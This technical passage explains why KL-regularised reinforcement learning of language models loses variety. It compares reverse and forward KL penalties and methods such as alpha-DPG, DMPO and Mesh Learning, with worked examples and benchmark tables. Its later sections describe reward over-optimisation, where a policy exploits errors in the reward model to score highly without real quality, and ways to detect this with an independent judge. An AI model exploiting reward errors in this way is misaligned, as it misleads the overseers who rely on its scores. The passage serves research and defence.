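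Other methods also change the target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the reward for each outcome by the policy's current probability of producing it. If training treats that probability as a constant, the policy converges to sampling outcomes in proportion to their rewards rather than their exponentiated rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would then have probabilities of 53% and 47%. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.01$, the exponential target would make the first about 22,000 times as likely as the second. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the reverse KL but reshapes the reference with a guide function, and reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics problems.

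### Targets the network cannot express

Dymetman built an example small enough for exact calculation in which the network itself prevents the policy from matching the target. Each sequence consists of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, and nine do. The reference distribution is slightly uneven, and about 35% of its samples pass. The policy is a bigram model, which generates each token from the previous one alone, so it cannot condition the last token on the first.

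Dymetman trained this policy with exact gradients, starting from the reference, at different temperatures.

| $\beta$ | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

As the temperature $\beta$ falls, the target approaches the reference conditioned on passing, which has an entropy of about 2.0, compared with about 3.1 for the reference itself. At low temperatures, the trained policy passes almost every time but has lost nearly all variety. Its total variation distance from the conditioned reference (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.67, while a search over bigram policies found one with a distance of 0.37. The pattern was the same for eight randomly generated references.

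A low $\beta$ has this effect because a policy's score under the objective is its pass rate minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference. In Dymetman's earlier example, three of the five completions pass. Suppose one policy keeps the passing completions in the right proportions but fails 7% of the time, while another fails only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single completion. The second policy scores higher when $\beta$ is below 0.064.

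However, the bigram model's limits explain only part of the collapse. The policy can pass every time only if the second token determines the first, so each middle token can follow only one first token. Such a policy can produce at most three of the nine passing sequences. One such set is 000, 111 and 222, which makes up about 51% of the conditioned reference, while 000 alone makes up about 33%. A policy that kept all three in their reference proportions would have a KL divergence of about 1.7 from the reference, compared with 2.2 for a policy that always writes 000. Both pass every time, so the policy with three sequences scores higher at every $\beta$. The last part of the collapse, from three sequences to one, was therefore a failure of training.

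### Training that overshoots

Dymetman let the last token depend on both earlier ones so that the network could express the target, but the policy still collapsed at low $\beta$. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse, so the result depends on the path that training takes as well as on the target.

One possible reason is that the policy gradient described earlier scales each completion's update by its probability, so the more common of two equally good answers gets larger updates.

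Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another 10% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the odds between the two correct answers widen from 4:1 to about 30:1 when the pass rate reaches 99%, and to about 93:1 at 99.9%, even though both answers earn the same reward. A KL penalty would eventually restore the odds to 4:1, but its effect on the rare answer, like the reward's, is proportional to that answer's probability, so recovery can be very slow. This may be why the runs with 1 and 2 lost more variety than their target required.

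Prolonged training can even reduce accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) found that GRPO and two of its variants improved for a while and then abruptly got worse. Neither a KL penalty nor one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average, prevented the drop. Huang et al. attribute it to training that concentrates on a single way of solving each problem.

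Their remedy, Mesh Learning, uses another language model to suggest four solution methods per problem and has the policy try all of them. It then applies a penalty if the probability of correct solutions rises much faster for one method than for the others. With Mesh Learning, Qwen3-4B averaged 56.7% on problems from the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3% for the best baselines, and its pass@128 was 32.6 points higher. Suggesting the methods without the balancing penalty brought little or no improvement, so the gains did not come from the suggestions alone.

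Huang and colleagues also prove that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty cannot prevent the policy from concentrating on one method if that method's reward exceeds all others' by enough, relative to $\beta$. For the KL penalty, this follows from applying the odds formula to methods instead of completions. When the reward gap is that large, the target itself is concentrated on one method, so better optimisation would not make the policy more diverse.

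### Forward KL

Many papers attribute the loss of variety to the reverse KL. The reverse KL averages over the policy's own samples, so a good completion that the policy no longer produces hardly affects it, though the same completion can make the forward KL large. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this difference matters only when the policy cannot match the target, since both divergences are zero when the two match.

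Minimizing the forward KL also has a disadvantage when the policy cannot match the target. In Dymetman's example, the bigram policy with the smallest forward KL from the conditioned reference passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the untrained reference. To cover all nine passing sequences, it must also produce many failures.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, let the developer choose a point between the two extremes. Their method, α-DPG, aims directly at the conditioned reference $p_{\mathrm{pass}}$ and gives each sampled completion the reward

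$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{pass}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1\right]$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the method minimises the forward KL. If a correct proof should have a probability of 1% and the policy gives it 0.01%, the ratio of target to policy probability is 100 and the proof gets a reward of 99. A failing completion gets a reward of −1. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the ratio's exponent approaches zero, so all correct completions count about equally and the method behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning. Very large ratios make training noisy, so Kruszewski and colleagues cap them. They also have to estimate the reference's pass rate for each prompt.

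On proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, α-DPG gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods compared when $\alpha$ was low, and the highest pass@1 when $\alpha$ was high.

Li and colleagues keep the ordinary reward but change the penalty. They identify the training problems that the model already solves reliably and, for these, train it on correct answers it generated before training. This approximates a forward KL penalty from the reference to the policy. They apply no penalty to the other problems. They trained Llama on Bird, a set of database questions, and also tested it on a different set, Spider.

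| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On Bird, the forward and reverse penalties did about equally well, and both left pass@16 below the original model's. The forward penalty did better on Spider, which was not in the training data. But only the new methods included further training on earlier correct answers, and only they treated easy problems separately. Training on the model's own correct answers, rather than the direction of the KL divergence, may therefore have prevented forgetting.

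A forward KL penalty is also different from minimising the forward KL to the exponential target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards still keep their reference odds, so a forward penalty does not help the rarer of the two proofs either.

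Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, approximate the forward KL to the target within each group of sampled completions. They note that FlowRL, the trajectory-balance method described earlier, still minimises the reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, computes a softmax of the group's rewards and trains the policy's length-normalised probabilities to match it, using a squared error instead of the KL divergence to keep training stable. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, its solutions averaged 43.9% on a quality measure, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and its results in mathematics improved by 2.0%. Like FlowRL, DMPO compares only completions that the policy has sampled, so it cannot restore a kind of solution that has disappeared.

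Reverse KL sometimes does better than forward KL, even on measures that reward variety, such as pass@16. Yao and colleagues compared the two in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the K3 estimator in their FRPO method. Reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.8% to 75.6%) and the 2024 AIME (32.2% to 22.3%). Forward KL scored higher on the 2025 AIME (18.9% to 11.8%). When Yao and colleagues subtracted a rough baseline from the penalty, the results were mixed, and forward KL did better on MATH500.

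Forward KL may keep more randomness than mathematics problems need. Varied wrong answers don't help, so a method that preserves the reference model's whole distribution can perform worse than one that concentrates on solutions that work. The best direction for the KL penalty probably depends on how strong the reference model is and how the method implements the penalty.

### Errors in the reward

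A policy that matches its target perfectly can still be bad if the scores are wrong. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality $u$ plus an error $e$. The target is then

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(u(x,y)/\beta)\exp(e(x,y)/\beta)$$

An error of $e$ in a completion's score multiplies its weight by $\exp(e/\beta)$. Suppose the reference produces a bad completion once in a million attempts, and all other completions have the same score. By the odds formula, an error that lifts the bad completion's score $\beta\ln(10^6 - 1) \approx 13.8\beta$ above the rest makes it as likely as all of them combined. At $\beta = 0.05$ this is only 0.69, less than one standard deviation if the scores are normalised. When the other scores vary, the error must lift the bad completion $13.8\beta$ above their soft value, which is higher than their average because the good completions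 also gain weight. The same calculation applies to a group of flawed completions with a combined probability of one in a million, such as all texts that use some phrase the reward model overrates.

Pass/fail rewards limit this effect. Suppose the reference gives a correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer that passes the checker 0.1% of the time. Both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so wrong answers make up about 1% of the answers that pass, however low $\beta$ is. MARA removes this protection because it gives rare passing answers a larger bonus than common ones.

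Errors in the score don't always make lower temperatures harmful. Suppose that under the reference, true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance ½. The score then has a standard deviation of 1 and, as in the earlier example of normal scores, averages $1/\beta$ higher under the target. Half of that gain is real, so lowering $\beta$ still improves true quality. At $\beta = 0.25$, the average score rises by 4 and average true quality rises by 2.

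### Heavy-tailed rewards

The normal distribution has light tails: extreme scores are so rare that exponentiating them leaves a finite average. Suppose instead that the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for every $t \ge 1$. The partition function is then

$$Z = \int_1^\infty \frac{2}{t^3}\,\exp(t/\beta)\,dt = \infty$$

If the probability of a score above $t$ falls as a power of $t$, the exponential grows faster than that probability shrinks, so the normalizing constant $Z$ is infinite at every temperature $\beta$ and no target distribution exists. If the probability is instead $e^{-t}$, $Z$ is finite only when $\beta$ is above 1, so lowering the temperature to 1 or below leaves no target distribution.

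Without a target, the objective has no maximum. Take the reference with the $1/t^2$ tail, whose average score is 2. A policy copies it 99.9% of the time, and otherwise samples only from completions that score above a million. Those completions have a total reference probability of $10^{-12}$ and an average score of two million. The policy's average score rises to about 2,000, while its KL divergence from the reference is at most

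$$0.001 \times \ln 10^{12} \approx 0.028$$

A higher threshold with a suitably smaller share would raise the score further and reduce the KL divergence at the same time.

If the extreme scores are errors, the gain in reward does not reflect a gain in quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that when errors have heavy tails, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with a tiny KL divergence from the original model while being no more useful than it. When errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty does improve true quality. They also measured the tails of several open reward models and found them consistent with light tails.

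Capping completion length keeps $Z$ finite, but a few extreme and probably mistaken scores can still dominate it. Capping the reward limits their influence but does not correct errors in scores up to the cap.

The over-optimisation observed so far in language models comes from ordinary errors in the reward model, not infinite partition functions. In the chat experiment above, RLOO scored higher than GRPO with the reward model used in training but no higher with the separate one. In the earlier runs by Ackermann and colleagues, two policies had similar scores from the trained reward model but very different true rewards. Heavy tails would make over-optimisation worse, but training against a light-tailed reward model can still produce a bad policy.

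### Telling the causes apart

With pass/fail rewards, a trained model whose pass@k falls below the original model's must have departed from the target. The exponential target raises the pass rate on every problem that the original model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so a policy that matched it would have at least the original model's pass@k, even if its correct answers were all alike. The reverse-KL run above scored 71.8% on Bird, below the original model's 75.0%. A narrow target can't explain that drop, so the policy must have departed from the target, at least on the test questions, which it had not seen in training.

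A developer can check whether the target itself is narrow by looking at the reference's passing answers, which follow the target's low-temperature limit. If they are as similar to one another as the trained policy's correct answers, the narrowness comes from the target, and the developer needs a different reward or reference. If they are more varied, training has lost some of that variety.

For other rewards, the net reward gives a similar test, because at the target it is the same for every completion. In the earlier example of two correct answers, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, the initial policy is the reference, and training has reached a 99% pass rate, with the common answer 30 times as likely as the rare one. The common answer then has a net reward of 0.91 and the rare one 1.11, so the rare answer is less likely than it would be at the target. The test must include completions from the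 reference, because a policy that has collapsed to one answer gets the same net reward on all its own samples and would look as if it had reached the target.

The measured departure from the target also depends on the choice of distance. In the bigram experiment, lowering $\beta$ at first reduced the total variation distance, because the policy moved probability away from failing sequences. The forward KL increased throughout, because it reflected the loss of probability on some passing sequences.

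If the policy has missed the target, supervised training on samples from the target shows whether the network could have matched it. If the network fits those samples well but still collapses under reinforcement learning, the problem is optimisation, and reducing $\beta$ gradually may fix it. If it fits them poorly, as the bigram model does, a larger network may help. As an early warning during training, Huang and colleagues measure how strongly the updates from different completions to the same prompt point in the same direction. In their runs, this measure crossed its alarm threshold before accuracy fell, but it cannot show whether the target or the optimiser caused the concentration.

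Detecting reward errors requires a judge that played no part in training, such as a person or a separate reward model. If the training score rises while the judge's score falls, the policy is exploiting errors. To check whether the target has the same fault, the developer can draw samples from it by importance resampling and have the judge score them. Resampling uses no optimiser, so if these samples score below ordinary samples from the reference, the reward is at fault. Resampling is impractical at very low temperatures, but the developer can repeat the test at several higher temperatures and see where the judge's score starts to fall.
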